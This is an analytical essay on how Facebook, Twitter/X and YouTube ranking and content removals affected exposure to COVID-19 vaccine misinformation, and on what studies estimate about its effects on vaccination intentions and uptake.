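Facebook provided some evidence of the campaign's reach and effects in *Taking action to combat COVID-19 vaccine misinformation* (2021). It had given more than $30 million in advertising credits since January, which paid for an estimated 10 billion ad impressions. One set of messages in the feed had increased belief in key facts about vaccine safety and testing by 3% across five countries, though Facebook did not explain how it measured this change. West Virginia had reported a significant increase in registrations after Facebook began notifying residents that they were eligible.

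The Journal published its article on 17 September. Nick Clegg, then Facebook's vice president of global affairs, replied the next day in *What the Wall Street Journal Got Wrong* (2021), accusing the newspaper of deliberate mischaracterisation. In a passage quoted by the D.C. Attorney General's Office, he argued that health organisations kept posting because their own measurements showed the posts promoted vaccines effectively, "despite negative comments". UNICEF's statement supports his argument. In October, when the AP and other outlets reported on more of Haugen's documents, a Facebook spokeswoman said the documents did not reflect the considerable progress the company had made since.

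The Attorney General's office concluded that Clegg had played down harms that Facebook's researchers had described. The two positions are compatible, since a post can do good overall while its comments do harm. The office was investigating whether Meta had misled consumers, and its main finding was that Meta had publicised how much misinformation it removed without telling users how much remained, or that its rules did not cover everything users regarded as misinformation.

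### Ranking, comments and moderation

Facebook's documents give a rough idea of how much feed ranking contributed. If the June 2020 change and the trust-based ranking each had the effect that staff measured, and the effects multiply, together they would have cut exposure to false health posts by about 18% to 21%. That would be a useful reduction on a platform of Facebook's size, but about four fifths of the exposure would have remained. The estimate combines different tests and slightly different kinds of content, and it leaves out any long-term effect of ranking on what people write.

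In one memo, Facebook staff found that more than a fifth of English-language vaccine posts were hostile to vaccination. In another, they estimated that 25% to 50% of the vaccine content people saw was vaccine-sceptical. The second figure could be higher because the ranking gave hostile posts more than their share of views, or because "vaccine-sceptical" is a broader category than "hostile".

The trouble in the comments came mostly from how Facebook had designed them. Anyone could comment on a health authority's public post, almost as often as they liked, and everyone who saw the post could read the comments. This would have happened in a chronological feed too. The pursuit of engagement may still have influenced the design, because a company that counts comments as success has a reason to make commenting easy. In that case, engagement would have had its effect through product decisions, which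 changing the feed's value function would not reverse.

Weak moderation let the problem grow. Staff could not demote comments that their software did not recognise, and even the tools for posts sometimes failed badly. One English post saying that vaccines were experimental and "you are in the experiment" received three million views and 53,000 reshares. Facebook's systems had misclassified it as Romanian and so did not demote it.

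Better software would have only partly helped, because much of the discouraging content was doubt or personal experience that broke no rule. Staff worried that the harm from such content "may be substantial". A post describing a bad reaction to a vaccine might give doctors useful information but also frighten other readers. Facebook's head of health, Kang-Xing Jin, wrote that it was hard to draw the line on posts about personal experiences with vaccines.

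## What changes when engagement ranking is switched off or posts are removed

Facebook's ranking may have given vaccine-sceptical posts extra readers, but some people were looking for such posts and would have found them in any feed. Click records don't show which readers belong to which group. *Estimating the Causal Impact of Recommendation Systems from Observational Data* (2015) illustrates the problem with a shopper who looks at winter gloves on Amazon and then clicks on a recommended hat. A simple count attributes that click to the recommender, although the shopper might have searched for a hat anyway. Such counts attribute roughly 10 to 30% of a site's activity to recommendations, which is too high according to the paper, possibly by a lot.

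To measure the effect of engagement ranking or post removal, researchers need to know what people would have seen without it. Some have switched the ranking off for a random group of users, and others have tracked what happened after a platform removed posts. The ranking experiments are mostly about politics, so they provide only indirect evidence about the vaccine case.

### Amplified compared with what?

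Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets under one ranking compared with a named alternative ranking:

amplification = (exposure under the ranking ÷ exposure under the alternative) − 1

*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) compared users who had the ranked timeline with a long-running holdout group, 1% of Twitter's users, who had a chronological one. The researchers counted a tweet as seen once half of it had been on screen for half a second. In Canada, tweets by Conservative politicians were amplified by 167%, meaning that users with the ranked timeline were 2.67 times as likely to see one. Tweets by Liberal politicians were amplified by 43%. The main right-wing party gained more than the main left-wing party in six of the seven countries studied. However, when the researchers measured each politician separately, they found no link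 between party and amplification. These results can both be true because politicians whose audiences overlap add less to their party's total reach.

*Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024), a study of X during the 2024 US election, used a different baseline. It compared the timelines of left-leaning and right-leaning test accounts with those of politically balanced ones. This measures how much X's treatment of users varies with their politics. An account that X promoted equally to everyone would score zero, even if a chronological feed would never have shown it.

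The choice can reverse the answer. Suppose 120 of every 1,000 users see a story about a death after vaccination under a platform's current ranking. The table gives invented figures for four alternatives to that ranking.

| Alternative ranking | Users per 1,000 who would see the story | Amplification by the current ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Newest posts first | 150 | −20% |
| Current ranking without its quality scores | 240 | −50% |
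| What users say they want to see | 100 | +20% |
| Trustworthiness of the source | 80 | +50% |

The platform could claim that its ranking holds the story back, a critic could claim that it spreads the story, and both claims would be true. Neither comparison would isolate the effect of the engagement predictions, which would require the platform to run the same ranking without them.

Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one also does not show why the ranked feed is angrier. Users might prefer the angrier posts from the accounts they follow, but stated preferences do not fully explain the difference. In the Twitter audit by Milli and colleagues, a timeline built from what users said they wanted was less angry than the ranked one.

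### Facebook and Instagram without the algorithm

In the best-known experiment, a team of academics and Meta staff gave a random group of Facebook and Instagram users a chronological feed from 24 September to 23 December 2020 and compared them with users who kept the normal feed. *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) describes the experiment.

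People given a chronological feed spent 20% less time on Facebook and 10% less on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share of content they saw from untrustworthy sources rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. Their total exposure probably rose by less, because they spent less time there. If views fell in line with time, they saw about 36% more untrustworthy content on Facebook (0.8 × 1.7 = 1.36) and 8% more on Instagram.

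Polarisation and other political attitudes did not measurably change. The researchers concluded that algorithms "may not be the root cause" of growing polarisation. The ranked feed had shown people less political content than the unranked feed, and far less content from untrustworthy sources. Kevin Munger, a political scientist, hoped the study would end what he considered the wrong criticisms of "the algorithm". He saw no reason why a platform would want to promote politics.

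Tech Policy Press' *What can we learn from the first studies* draws a different lesson from another experiment in the same research project, which reduced the content people saw from like-minded sources by about a third. Facebook's normal ranking showed people more uncivil language and less content from sources with opposing views than this modified ranked feed did. Facebook's ranking therefore looked better than a chronological feed on one measure and worse than the modified one on another.

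The chronological test is good evidence that Facebook's full ranking system showed users less untrustworthy content than a chronological feed would have. Like the platforms' own holdout experiments, it cannot separate the effect of the engagement predictions from that of the quality scores.

### The dispute over emergency measures

Facebook also changed the normal feed during the experiment, introducing 63 temporary "break glass" measures around the 3 November election to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that the original paper had not reported these measures. Using a separate Facebook dataset covering more than a thousand news outlets, they estimated that untrustworthy outlets' share of news views fell by about 24% after the election and stayed lower until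 early March 2021. Readers of the original paper could therefore have attributed the effects of the emergency measures to Facebook's usual algorithm.

The public knows little about most of the measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes twelve of them, based on a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped write. One demoted posts in proportion to the probability, as estimated by Facebook's software, that they were hateful or incited violence. Another demoted news publishers with low quality ratings. Facebook ended several measures around the start of December and brought them back after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January, so some were active for only part of the experiment.

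A rough calculation suggests that the measures affect the size of the result more than its direction. The original study found 40.9% less untrustworthy content in the normal feed than in the chronological one, so the chronological feed had about 70% more. If the measures cut the untrustworthy share by 24% on the 51 of the experiment's 91 days from 3 November, the everyday ranking, without the measures, would have shown about 32% less than the chronological feed. If they had applied throughout, it would still have shown 22% less. These figures are illustrative, because the two teams defined untrustworthy content differently. Bagchi and colleagues note that a surge in election falsehoods may have hidden part of the measures' effect.

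The original researchers stood by their conclusions. They replied that they had compared the chronological feed with the ranking Facebook used at the time, and that readers should not apply the results to other periods. Their paper, they noted, had warned that a different ranking might give different results. Courthouse News' *Researchers question claim about Facebook news algorithm curbing election misinformation* reports this reply and Meta's statement that it had been open about the measures. Michael Wagner, the project's independent observer, said Facebook had announced the changes publicly but the researchers had not discussed them much.

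The finding on attitudes is less vulnerable to this criticism. If the emergency measures made the two feeds more different than usual, even that larger difference produced no detectable change in people's politics.

### Switching X's algorithm on

Gauthier and colleagues suspected that switching an algorithm off was the wrong test, because people might keep the habits they had formed while using it. X offered both an algorithmic and a chronological feed in 2023, so the researchers could run an experiment without the company's help. They randomly assigned 4,965 active American users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. About a quarter had already been using the chronological feed, so the researchers could also study the effect of switching the algorithm on.

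The table gives the effects in standard deviations, compared with people who stayed on the feed they already had.

| Outcome | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04 |
| Belief that criminal investigations of Donald Trump were unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00 |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01 |
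| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Turning on the algorithm increased engagement and made some opinions more conservative, but turning it off had no statistically significant effects. The shifts were small. An effect of 0.12 standard deviations would move a person from the 50th percentile of opinion to about the 55th.

The algorithm showed posts by political activists 27% more often than the chronological feed did, and posts by news organisations 58% less often. People who switched the algorithm on began following more conservative activists, and would have kept seeing those activists' posts after returning to a chronological feed. Their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched it on. A chronological feed therefore does not show what users would have chosen without an algorithm,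 and tests that compare the algorithm with it may understate the algorithm's influence.

This could plausibly explain why the Facebook experiment found no change in attitudes, but the evidence has gaps. The estimated effects of switching the algorithmic feed on come from only 1,206 people, all of whom had chosen the chronological feed. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar differences, but these people may also differ from other users in personality or in how they react to what they read. X in 2023 also differed from Facebook in 2020 in its owner, its users and the amount of political content.

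### What tests on readers miss

These experiments also cannot detect the effect Clementson describes on the supply of posts, because they hardly change the incentives of the people who write them. If a platform gives 1% of its users a chronological feed, someone who posts alarming vaccine stories can still reach the other 99% through the engagement ranking, and so has little reason to change what they post.

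Readers also influence one another. Huszár and colleagues note that people in Twitter's chronological group still saw tweets shared by people with ranked timelines, who may have found them through the algorithm. This makes the two groups more alike, so the measured amplification is probably lower than the true amplification. To detect either effect, a platform would need to change the feeds of a whole community at once and compare it with similar communities.

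### After Facebook removed anti-vaccine posts

If people want anti-vaccine content enough to look for it, removing some of it may have little effect on how much attention the rest gets. Broniatowski, Simons and colleagues tested this in *The efficacy of Facebook's vaccine misinformation policies and architecture* (2023), using public data from before and after Facebook began removing vaccine misinformation. In November 2020 the company took down one of its largest anti-vaccine pages. In December it announced that it would remove false claims about COVID-19 vaccines, and in February 2021 it extended the policy to all vaccines.

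The researchers followed 216 pages and 100 groups that mainly discussed vaccines. Only administrators can post on a page, whereas any member can post in a group. For each kind, the researchers estimated a trend from the year before 15 November 2020, projected it forward to February 2022, and compared the projection with what happened. They used pro-vaccine pages and groups to check for events that affected both sides.

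In the table, 1 means that activity matched the projected trend. The brackets give the 95% confidence intervals.

| Where | Posts | Engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-vaccine pages | 0.49 (0.45–0.53) | 0.73 (0.28–1.90) |
| Pro-vaccine pages | 0.72 (0.67–0.76) | 0.78 (0.69–0.88) |
| Anti-vaccine groups | 0.32 (0.27–0.38) | 1.33 (1.05–1.69) |
| Pro-vaccine groups | 1.15 (0.92–1.45) | 1.09 (0.97–1.23) |

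Facebook removed 37 of the 114 anti-vaccine pages and 28 of the 92 anti-vaccine groups. Anti-vaccine posts fell to about half the expected number on pages and to about a third of the expected number in groups, but the researchers did not find a matching fall in engagement. Engagement in groups was a third higher than expected.

The evidence that the number of posts fell is much stronger than the evidence that engagement did not fall. For engagement on anti-vaccine pages, the interval runs from a 72% fall to a 90% rise, so the study could have missed a large drop. Engagement in anti-vaccine groups clearly rose compared with their own earlier trend, but the rise is not clear when compared with pro-vaccine groups, of which there were only eight.

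The policy is also hard to judge because COVID-19 vaccines became available just as the removals began. The authors suggest that hesitant people may have wanted more information about a new vaccine. Engagement might have risen further without the removals. The study is therefore good evidence that the policy did not make anti-vaccine content unpopular, but weaker evidence that it had no effect on engagement.

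The remaining content was not clearly less harmful. Posts alleging severe reactions to COVID-19 vaccines and posts promoting alternative medicine each made up a larger share of the content on anti-vaccine pages than expected. Some of these claims were new, and Facebook's rules did not yet cover them.

### Demand, and other routes to the same content

Broniatowski and colleagues argue that the removals moved demand to the remaining pages and groups instead of reducing it. "People are out there and they want this stuff," Broniatowski said in Vox's *How Covid misinformation stayed one step ahead of Facebook* (2023). Links from anti-vaccine pages and groups to less moderated sites such as Rumble and BitChute roughly tripled. The researchers' simulation matched the later data best when they assumed that people whose pages had disappeared moved to other pages.

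Demand for anti-vaccine content could persist after removals because Facebook gave people several routes to it. Pages linked to one another, so followers of a deleted page could often find a similar one. Links between anti-vaccine pages fell to 30% of the expected level, but the network stayed connected.

Some pages and groups also routinely posted the same link within 33 seconds of each other, so copies survived if Facebook deleted one post. This coordination fell to 41% of the level expected from its earlier trend, but new groups appeared and reconnected parts of the network that the removals had separated.

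The main feed was a third route, since reactions to a post could raise its ranking. After Facebook stopped counting angry reactions in September 2020, they became about half as common as expected on anti-vaccine pages, while other reactions became more common. The researchers infer that anti-vaccine users found ways around the change. Another possibility is that posts provoking anger reached fewer people once angry reactions no longer counted. That would not explain why angry reactions rose in pro-vaccine groups, but it doesn't assume that anyone deliberately worked around the change.

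Ranking therefore still has a role in the demand explanation. People have to want the content, but the feed can help them find it and may also show it to people who were not looking for it.

### Twitter's removals

Twitter had fewer barriers between communities than Facebook, because any account could share a tweet by any other. In *Explaining Twitter's inability to effectively moderate content during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025), Broniatowski, Zhong and colleagues therefore predicted that removing posts would work even less well on Twitter. They examined more than 400 million tweets posted between February 2020 and December 2022. Twitter began removing vaccine misinformation in December 2020, and in March 2021 introduced a "five strikes" rule for accounts that repeatedly broke its policy.

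The removals seemed to work on the most prominent American sceptics, who included half of the "Disinformation Dozen". In the first phase, the odds that a tweet came from this group fell to about a third of what the earlier trend predicted. But other sceptical communities became more active. The sceptical communities' combined share of sampled vaccine tweets rose from about 25% before the policies to about 60% by the end of 2022. Each tweet also spread further, with retweets rising from about one per 500 followers to one per 200.

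An earlier study by McCabe and colleagues found that misinformation fell after Twitter suddenly removed 70,000 accounts in January 2021. The 2025 study found that activity also dropped sharply in the community that included Donald Trump's account, but neighbouring right-wing communities later became more active than expected. A study that covers only the targeted accounts, or only the weeks after a removal, can overstate how well the removal worked across the platform.

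The Twitter study does not claim that the policy caused the increase. It considers an outside event unlikely to have hidden a successful policy, since the event would have had to last for two years and affect sceptics much more than other users. But arguments over vaccine mandates fit much of that description. Mandates angered sceptics in particular, and the Facebook study found that they became a more common subject on anti-vaccine pages. Without the removals, sceptical tweets could have increased even more.

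### YouTube's recommendations and viewers' choices

*Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues, 2023) separated demand from recommendations more directly, using automated accounts that copied the viewing histories of real Americans. Four accounts first watched the same 60 videos from one person's history, so that YouTube had identical information about each. One account then continued with the videos that person had watched, while the other three followed YouTube's recommendations, for example by always playing the first video in the sidebar.

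The researchers had accounts copy the viewing of 125 people, deliberately including many heavy viewers of far-right channels. Accounts that then followed the recommendations watched videos that were, on average, less partisan than those watched by the people they had copied. The gap was largest for the heaviest viewers. When an account switched from far-right to moderate videos, far-right recommendations nearly disappeared from the sidebar within about 30 videos, but lasted longer on the homepage.

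These results count strongly against the idea that YouTube's recommendations were steadily pushing people towards extremes in 2021 and 2022. They fit the demand explanation, since viewers chose more partisan videos than the recommender offered. But the study compared recommendations with what people actually watched, which earlier recommendations may have shaped. It also measured political leaning, so it cannot show how YouTube treated vaccine videos, and it cannot show what the recommender did before YouTube overhauled it in 2019.

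### Who sees a post without looking for it

Total engagement mostly reflects the people who like and comment a lot, so it can hide changes in what everyone else sees. Suppose 5 of every 100 users seek out anti-vaccine posts and see 40 each in a month. The other 95 see 2 each, only because the feed shows them. That makes 200 views by people who were looking for the posts and 190 by people who were not. If a new ranking halves what the second group sees, total views fall by 24%. Total engagement may hardly change, because the first group does most of the liking and commenting, even though the people more likely to be undecided about vaccination now see half as many of these posts.

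Ranking can greatly affect this kind of exposure. When Facebook reduced the visibility of news between 2021 and 2024, reactions to news posts fell sharply, although Talaga and colleagues found that people's interest in news had not declined. Facebook's 2021 test of trust-based ranking also cut exposure to debunked vaccine claims without removing any demand for them. Ranking could therefore have had a substantial effect, especially on people who were not searching for the content, even if demand was as strong as Broniatowski and colleagues describe.

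The study by Broniatowski and colleagues is a reason not to rely on removals alone. They suggest that platforms could have codes for how information moves through them, much as buildings have safety codes. Such a code might cover how easily pages can recruit for one another or how often one person can post in many groups. Their data make a reasonable case for looking at these features, but they did not test a different design, so it is still unknown how much one would reduce exposure.

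## Whether the content lowered vaccination

Vaccine-sceptical posts undermine a vaccination campaign only if they lead some of the people who see them to skip or delay vaccination. Most research measures only whether such posts change what people believe or say they will do.

According to *Media Exposure and Its Association With Vaccine Attitudes, Intentions, and Hesitancy* (Leonforte, Nicosia and colleagues, 2026), the World Health Organization defines vaccine hesitancy as delaying or refusing vaccination when it is available, which is a behaviour. Other researchers use the term for a state of mind. *Types of HPV Vaccine Misinformation Circulating on Twitter (X)*, for example, quotes a definition of hesitancy as indecision "independently of behaviour". Someone with doubts may get vaccinated because an employer requires it, and someone who intends to get vaccinated may never get round to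 it. It is therefore safer to talk about intention (what people say they will do) and uptake (whether they get the vaccine).

*Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation* (van der Linden, Albarracín and colleagues, 2025), a consensus statement for the American Psychological Association, concludes that misinformation typically has very large effects on beliefs, modest effects on attitudes and small effects on intentions. There is less evidence on behaviour, because few studies measure it directly.

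### From 130 headlines to 13,206 links

Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand published the most detailed estimate for Facebook in *Science* in May 2024. They reasoned that a post can change behaviour on a large scale only if many people see it and it persuades those who do. They therefore estimated exposure and persuasive effect separately, then multiplied them.

VaccineNation's *Study investigates Facebook vaccine misinformation* describes two online experiments that measured persuasion among a total of 18,725 Americans. In one, 8,603 people saw either a neutral post or one of 40 items that fact-checkers had debunked. They answered questions before and after about their willingness to get a COVID-19 vaccine. Seeing a single false item lowered vaccination intentions by 1.5 percentage points on average. The effect did not differ significantly by age, gender or party, but it varied a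 lot between items, and some false items did not lower intentions.

The other experiment used 90 widely shared vaccine articles and 10,122 participants to test what made an article lower people's intentions to get vaccinated. Separate raters judged how surprising, plausible and familiar each headline was, which political party it favoured, and whether it suggested that the vaccine was harmful or helpful to health. Only the last judgement consistently predicted a headline's effect on intentions. False headlines lowered intentions more, but falsity was not a significant predictor once the researchers accounted for how much harm a headline implied. Nor did it matter significantly whether the headline came from a mainstream or a low-quality site.

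The researchers then used crowd ratings and language-processing software to predict the effect of every COVID-19 vaccine link that people had publicly shared more than 100 times on Facebook between January and March 2021. There were 13,206 of these, and Facebook's data showed how many views each had received. The calculation for the platform's 233 million American users was essentially:

effect per user = sum over all links of (views × effect per view) ÷ number of users

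### Forty-six times the effect

Links that fact-checkers had flagged received 8.7 million views, about one for every 27 users and 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. According to CIDRAP's *Study*, a news report on the research, flagged links lowered vaccination intentions by an estimated 0.05 percentage points per user, while unflagged vaccine-sceptical links lowered them by an estimated 2.28 points, about 46 times as much.

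Flagged links were more persuasive per view than unflagged sceptical links. Dividing the flagged links' effect of 0.05 points per user by their 0.037 views per user gives about 1.3 points per view, close to the 1.5 points in the experiment. The unflagged links had 46 times the effect, which would have needed 400 million views if they had been equally persuasive. Since they were less persuasive, they must have had more than 400 million views.

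One news story, from the Chicago Tribune, accounted for a good deal of this exposure. Its headline began "A 'healthy' doctor died two weeks after getting a COVID-19 vaccine" and added that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the federal public health agency, was investigating. The headline was true, but there was no evidence that the vaccine had caused the death, according to AAAS's *Studied on social media*, a release from the publisher of *Science*. The article acknowledged the uncertainty, but most people who see a headline on social media probably never click through to the text, as MIT Sloan's *Misleading COVID-19 headlines from mainstream sources did more harm on Facebook* (2024) points out.

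The story had 54.9 million views, more than six times as many as all flagged links combined. If each view lowered intentions by only half a point, well under half the figure for flagged links, the story alone would have lowered intentions by 0.12 points per user. That is more than twice the effect of all flagged misinformation.

The comparison depends partly on how misinformation is defined. Van der Linden and colleagues define it as anything false "or otherwise misleading", and use the Tribune headline as an example. By that definition, the study shows that misinformation caused most of the harm and that fact-checkers missed most of that misinformation. If misinformation means only what fact-checkers have flagged, the main problem was accurate news that implied more than anyone knew. Both descriptions fit the same facts, but the second makes it clearer why a search for false statements would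 have missed the Tribune story.

The 46-fold figure is also compatible with fact-checking having helped, because Facebook demoted flagged links, which may be one reason so few people saw them. But demotion is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If it had cut views of flagged links by 80%, those links would have lowered intentions by 0.25 points without it, and the unflagged links would still have had about nine times the effect.

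### Three million people

According to an exploratory analysis by the researchers, as many as 3 million more Americans might have got vaccinated if Facebook users had seen none of this content. Allen calls this a "back-of-the-envelope estimate" in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024). A fall of 2.3 points among 233 million people would be about 5.4 million changed intentions, so the estimate implies that a little over half of these would have led to missed vaccinations.

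The true number could be higher or lower. The data covered only links, leaving out videos, photos, plain text and the comments that caused Facebook so much trouble, so VaccineNation describes the estimate as a lower bound. This is correct for the range of content, but other assumptions could make the figure too high. Participants in an experiment have to look at a headline, whereas a Facebook user may scroll past it. Participants also state their intentions minutes later, and the effect may fade before they have a chance to get vaccinated. Weighting by views counts a person's tenth alarming headline as fully as the first. People who missed the doctor's story on Facebook could also have seen it on television or heard it from a friend.

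The study also did not measure how many of the views came from Facebook's ranking. If ranking had increased views of sceptical links by 20%, a sixth of those views would not have happened without it, and it would account for about 500,000 of the 3 million. No published experiment has measured the real figure for sceptical news stories on Facebook, and ranking could even have reduced their views. The 3 million is therefore an estimate of the content's effect, however people came to see it.

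### Other experiments on intention

Earlier experiments gave conflicting results on whether misinformation changes vaccination intentions. *Measuring the impact of COVID-19 vaccine misinformation on vaccination intent* (Loomba et al., 2021) reports a randomised trial run in the UK and the United States before any COVID-19 vaccine was available. In the trial, misinformation reduced intentions by 6.2 percentage points in the UK and 6.4 in the United States among people who had said they would definitely accept a vaccine.

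De Saint Laurent, Murphy and colleagues (2022) doubt that result in *Measuring the effects of misinformation exposure and beliefs on behavioural intentions*. Participants in the trial saw five false items and, after each one, had to say whether it made them less inclined to get vaccinated. The repeated question may itself have influenced their answers. Their decision about vaccination was also still hypothetical.

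De Saint Laurent and colleagues ran three experiments with unvaccinated people, starting in June 2021. In the first, some participants read an invented anti-vaccine headline, such as one reporting that a former Pfizer employee had died in a suspicious crash just before exposing dangerous side effects. Their intentions to get vaccinated did not differ significantly from those of people who read neutral news. True headlines unfavourable to the vaccines had no significant effect either. Seeing the same false headline several times made people more likely to believe it but did not noticeably change their intentions.

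*Correcting COVID-19 vaccine misinformation in 10 countries* (Porter, Velez and Wood, 2023) also found changes in belief without detectable changes in intention, among 10,600 people. Misinformation made beliefs less accurate by 0.09 points on a four-point scale, and fact-checks made them more accurate by 0.16 points.

| Experiment | What participants saw | Change in vaccination intention |
|---|---|---|
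| Loomba and colleagues | Five false items | −6.2 points (UK), −6.4 points (US) |
| Allen, Watts and Rand | One debunked item | −1.5 points |
| De Saint Laurent and colleagues | One invented headline | None detected |
| Porter and colleagues | False claims popular in each country | None detected |

The experiments that found no effect could easily have missed one of 1.5 percentage points. If about half of people intend to get vaccinated, a fall of 1.5 points is about 0.03 standard deviations. The smallest effect on intention that Porter and colleagues could reliably detect was 0.27 standard deviations, about nine times as large, and they warn that they cannot rule out small effects. The first experiment by de Saint Laurent and colleagues could reliably detect differences of roughly 0.2. Allen, Watts and Rand were better able to detect a small effect because they asked the same people before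 and after, which removes much of the variation in people's initial answers.

Together, these experiments make a large effect from a single headline unlikely. They are compatible with a small effect, which can matter when a headline has 55 million views. But this also makes the estimate for Facebook uncertain, because a modest error in the effect per view would change the total by hundreds of thousands of people.

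### Time on social media and false beliefs

In *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions*, Li, Bond and colleagues (2026) found no sign that people who used social media more were worse at telling true claims from false ones. You might expect that pattern if misinformation on social media had misled the public on a large scale. They surveyed a panel of Americans, 1,200 at the start, in seven monthly waves from December 2020 to June 2021. Before each wave, they picked COVID-19 stories that had recently drawn a lot of engagement and turned the central claims into statements, some true and some false. Participants rated each statement, and software on their devices recorded their use of Facebook, Twitter, YouTube and Instagram.

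The researchers scored how well each person told true statements from false ones on a scale from 0 (always wrong) to 1 (always right), with 0.5 for guessing. The average was about 0.75. Recorded use of the four platforms had no statistically significant link with the score, even among people who called a platform their most important source of news. People who reported using YouTube or Twitter more scored very slightly higher, but the tracking data did not show the same pattern.

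This finding and an estimate of 3 million lost vaccinations could both be right, because the two studies measured different things. Li and colleagues measured time on a platform, and an hour on Facebook might include posts about a cousin's wedding, a clinic's opening hours and the story about the doctor. They did not track which vaccine posts people saw or ask whether those posts changed anyone's plans.

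The Tribune story also shows how a person can become less willing to get vaccinated without believing anything false. A reader who correctly remembers that a doctor died two weeks after vaccination and that the CDC investigated would score well in the panel study, but could still count in the experiments by Allen, Watts and Rand as someone the headline had made less willing to get vaccinated.

Both studies suggest that outright falsehoods had a limited effect overall. Allen, Watts and Rand attribute only 0.05 points to flagged misinformation, which is far too small an effect for Li and colleagues' panel to detect. But Li and colleagues provide good evidence against the stronger claim that ordinary social media use left large numbers of Americans unable to recognise false claims about COVID-19. They acknowledge that social media use may still have misled some groups, such as the small minority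 who see most of the false content.

### Evidence on vaccinations

Uptake is harder to study because researchers cannot randomly assign people to months of anti-vaccine posts. Most compare places instead. *Online misinformation is linked to early COVID-19 vaccination hesitancy and refusal* (Pierri, Perry and colleagues, 2022) measured how often Twitter users in each American state shared vaccine stories from low-credibility sites. States with more of this sharing vaccinated fewer people per day in late March 2021, with a correlation of −0.49, and the link remained after the researchers accounted for how Republican each state was. Their model predicts that uptake falls by about 20% from the lowest level of misinformation to the highest.

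The same data give some support to using intentions. States where more people said they would refuse a vaccine vaccinated more slowly, with a correlation of −0.71. Because this correlation is across states, it does not show how many individuals did as they said.

The finding may not hold elsewhere. *A population level study on the determinants of COVID-19 vaccination rates* applied the same Twitter measure to 855 counties and found no significant link with the share of people who were unvaccinated. In the vast majority of counties, though, higher Fox News viewership was associated with a larger unvaccinated share. The results may differ because Pierri and colleagues counted vaccinations in a single week, and misinformation might have delayed some vaccinations without preventing them. The Twitter measure may also have partly reflected political and media habits that the county study captured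 better. Pierri and colleagues caution that their results do not establish cause, since hesitant people may be the ones who post misinformation.

Bollenbacher, Menczer and Bryden (2024), in *Effects of Antivaccine Tweets on COVID-19 Vaccinations, Cases, and Deaths*, do claim a causal effect. They adapted a standard model of an epidemic by dividing people who could still catch the virus into those willing and those unwilling to get vaccinated. In each county, willing people become unwilling at a rate of:

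γ = γₚ + γₑ × E

Here E is the county's recent exposure to anti-vaccine tweets, which the researchers estimated from how often its users retweeted people in other counties. γₑ is the effect of that exposure, and γₚ covers every other influence. If the tweets made no difference, γₑ would be zero. The best fit to data from February to August 2021 gave γₑ a value of 0.21, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.26.

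They estimate from this that anti-vaccine tweets led about 750,000 Americans to refuse vaccination, causing at least 29,000 extra cases and 430 extra deaths. In their model, 27 million people became unwilling to be vaccinated over the same months, so the tweets account for less than 3% of the change.

The researchers allowed each county its own starting level of hesitancy, and the effect disappeared when they shuffled the exposure data among counties. But the model uses the same γₚ for every county. If a local politician or radio host turned people in some counties against the vaccine, and those counties also retweeted more anti-vaccine posts, the model's estimate of Twitter's effect would include that change. Shuffling would not expose this error, because it would also break the link between the local influence and the retweets. The 750,000 figure is therefore plausible under the stated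 assumptions, but it is much weaker evidence than a randomised trial would provide.

Recent reviews confirm that there is little firm evidence. Of the 36 studies of media and vaccination that Leonforte and colleagues reviewed in 2026, 26 were surveys at a single point in time. Some of these had opposite results. In Croatia, people who relied on social networks for information had much lower odds of being vaccinated against COVID-19, whereas American adults who looked up health information online had higher odds of being vaccinated against flu. Behaviour can also influence beliefs, rather than the other way round. Van der Linden and colleagues cite an analysis in which people's behaviour during the pandemic predicted whether they later believed conspiracy theories about it.

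There is some evidence that misleading health news can affect vaccine uptake. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite a study in Italy, where childhood immunisation fell after media coverage of the false claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine causes autism. That claim circulated for years in many outlets, so the study supports the general idea that coverage can lower vaccination more than it supports any particular estimate of Facebook's effect in 2021.

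### What a ranking would have to target

By Allen, Watts and Rand's estimates, removing every link that fact-checkers flagged on Facebook would have prevented 0.05 of the 2.33 percentage points of lost vaccination intentions, or about 2%. The 2021 test of trust-based ranking cut exposure to debunked claims by nearly 12%. By the same estimates, that would have prevented 12% of the 0.05 points, which is 0.006 points, or about 14,000 people among 233 million users. The ranking may have done more good by showing people more official health information, but the published results include no figure for exposure to accurate but alarming news.

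Low-credibility sites received only 5.1% of views of vaccine links, so demoting them would have left most of the sceptical content in place. A ranking based on trust in sources might even have shown the Tribune story to more people, because it came from a well-regarded newspaper.

A platform could instead demote the links with the highest estimated harm. To estimate it, the platform would predict how strongly each headline suggests that a vaccine is dangerous and multiply that by the expected number of views. This would catch the doctor's story, but it could also suppress a warning people need. If a vaccine turned out to have a rare but serious side effect, an accurate report would strongly imply harm and attract many readers, so the platform would demote it too. The estimate includes lost vaccinations but not the benefit of informing people about a real risk.

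Allen, Watts and Rand call the choice between these values "an extremely challenging normative question", and whether a platform may demote accurate news at all depends on its authority as well as the evidence. Some measures would lose less information than demotion. The Tribune story alone received about 2% of all views of vaccine links, so staff could check the few most-viewed stories by hand. Allen suggests that platforms prioritise reviewing people and organisations with the most followers. Rand wants editors to ask whether a headline will leave readers with a false impression, even if every word is true.

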